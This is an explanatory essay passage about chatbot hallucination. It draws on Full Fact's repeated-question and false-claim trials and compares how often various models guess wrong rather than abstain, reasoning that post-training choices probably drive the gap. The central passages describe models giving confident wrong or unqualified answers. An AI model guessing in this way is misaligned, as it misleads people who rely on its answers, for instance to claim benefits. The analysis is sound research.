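Tests built to be difficult are a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the overall picture as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions.

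The chatbots' mistakes were mostly overclaims that left out a qualification, rather than inventions like a made-up birthday. Chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current after a policy or figure had changed, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. These statements would be correct with a date or place attached, but without it they could still mislead someone who relied on them to claim a benefit.

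In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. At least some of these corrections therefore depended on a published fact-check, which can't exist yet in the first hours of a news story. Full Fact chose claims likely to cause trouble, and the 39 errors can't be converted into a rate without the total number of answers.

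### Similar text, different habits

The gap between models is the evidence most relevant to the argument from human text. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer in about 69% of the cases where it didn't give a right one, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were even further apart on the original version, at about 86% and 17%. All of these models were presumably first trained on very large, broadly similar collections of human writing. If that writing determined how often a model guesses, their rates should be much closer. Developers probably made different choices later, for instance about how to reward a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

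However, this isn't a controlled comparison. The developers don't publish their training data, which may differ more than outsiders assume. One developer may have pretrained on far more machine-written text, including examples of when to decline a question. In that case, part of the gap would come from pretraining, but from the machine-written text rather than the human-written text.

The models also fail on different questions. Fable gets more questions right, so the ones it fails may include more subjects that it has half learned, and models seem most likely to guess on those. Two models that were equally prone to guessing could then have different hallucination rates. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points when Carbon's accuracy is only about 9 points lower.

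Comparing settings within a single model avoids some of these problems, because the pretraining text stays the same. Turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning at the low setting cut its hallucination rate on legal questions by almost 18 percentage points. In the earlier SimpleQA comparison, instructing GPT-5-mini to guess nearly eliminated its abstentions. These results don't show what the models learned from human text, but they do show that other factors can greatly change how a model answers.

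A better comparison would extend the experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of one base model get different post-training. Researchers could run it on a model whose training data are public, such as one of the OLMo models, and then repeat it with a second base model trained on different text. That would show how much of the variation comes from pretraining and how much from post-training, which comparisons of commercial assistants cannot show.
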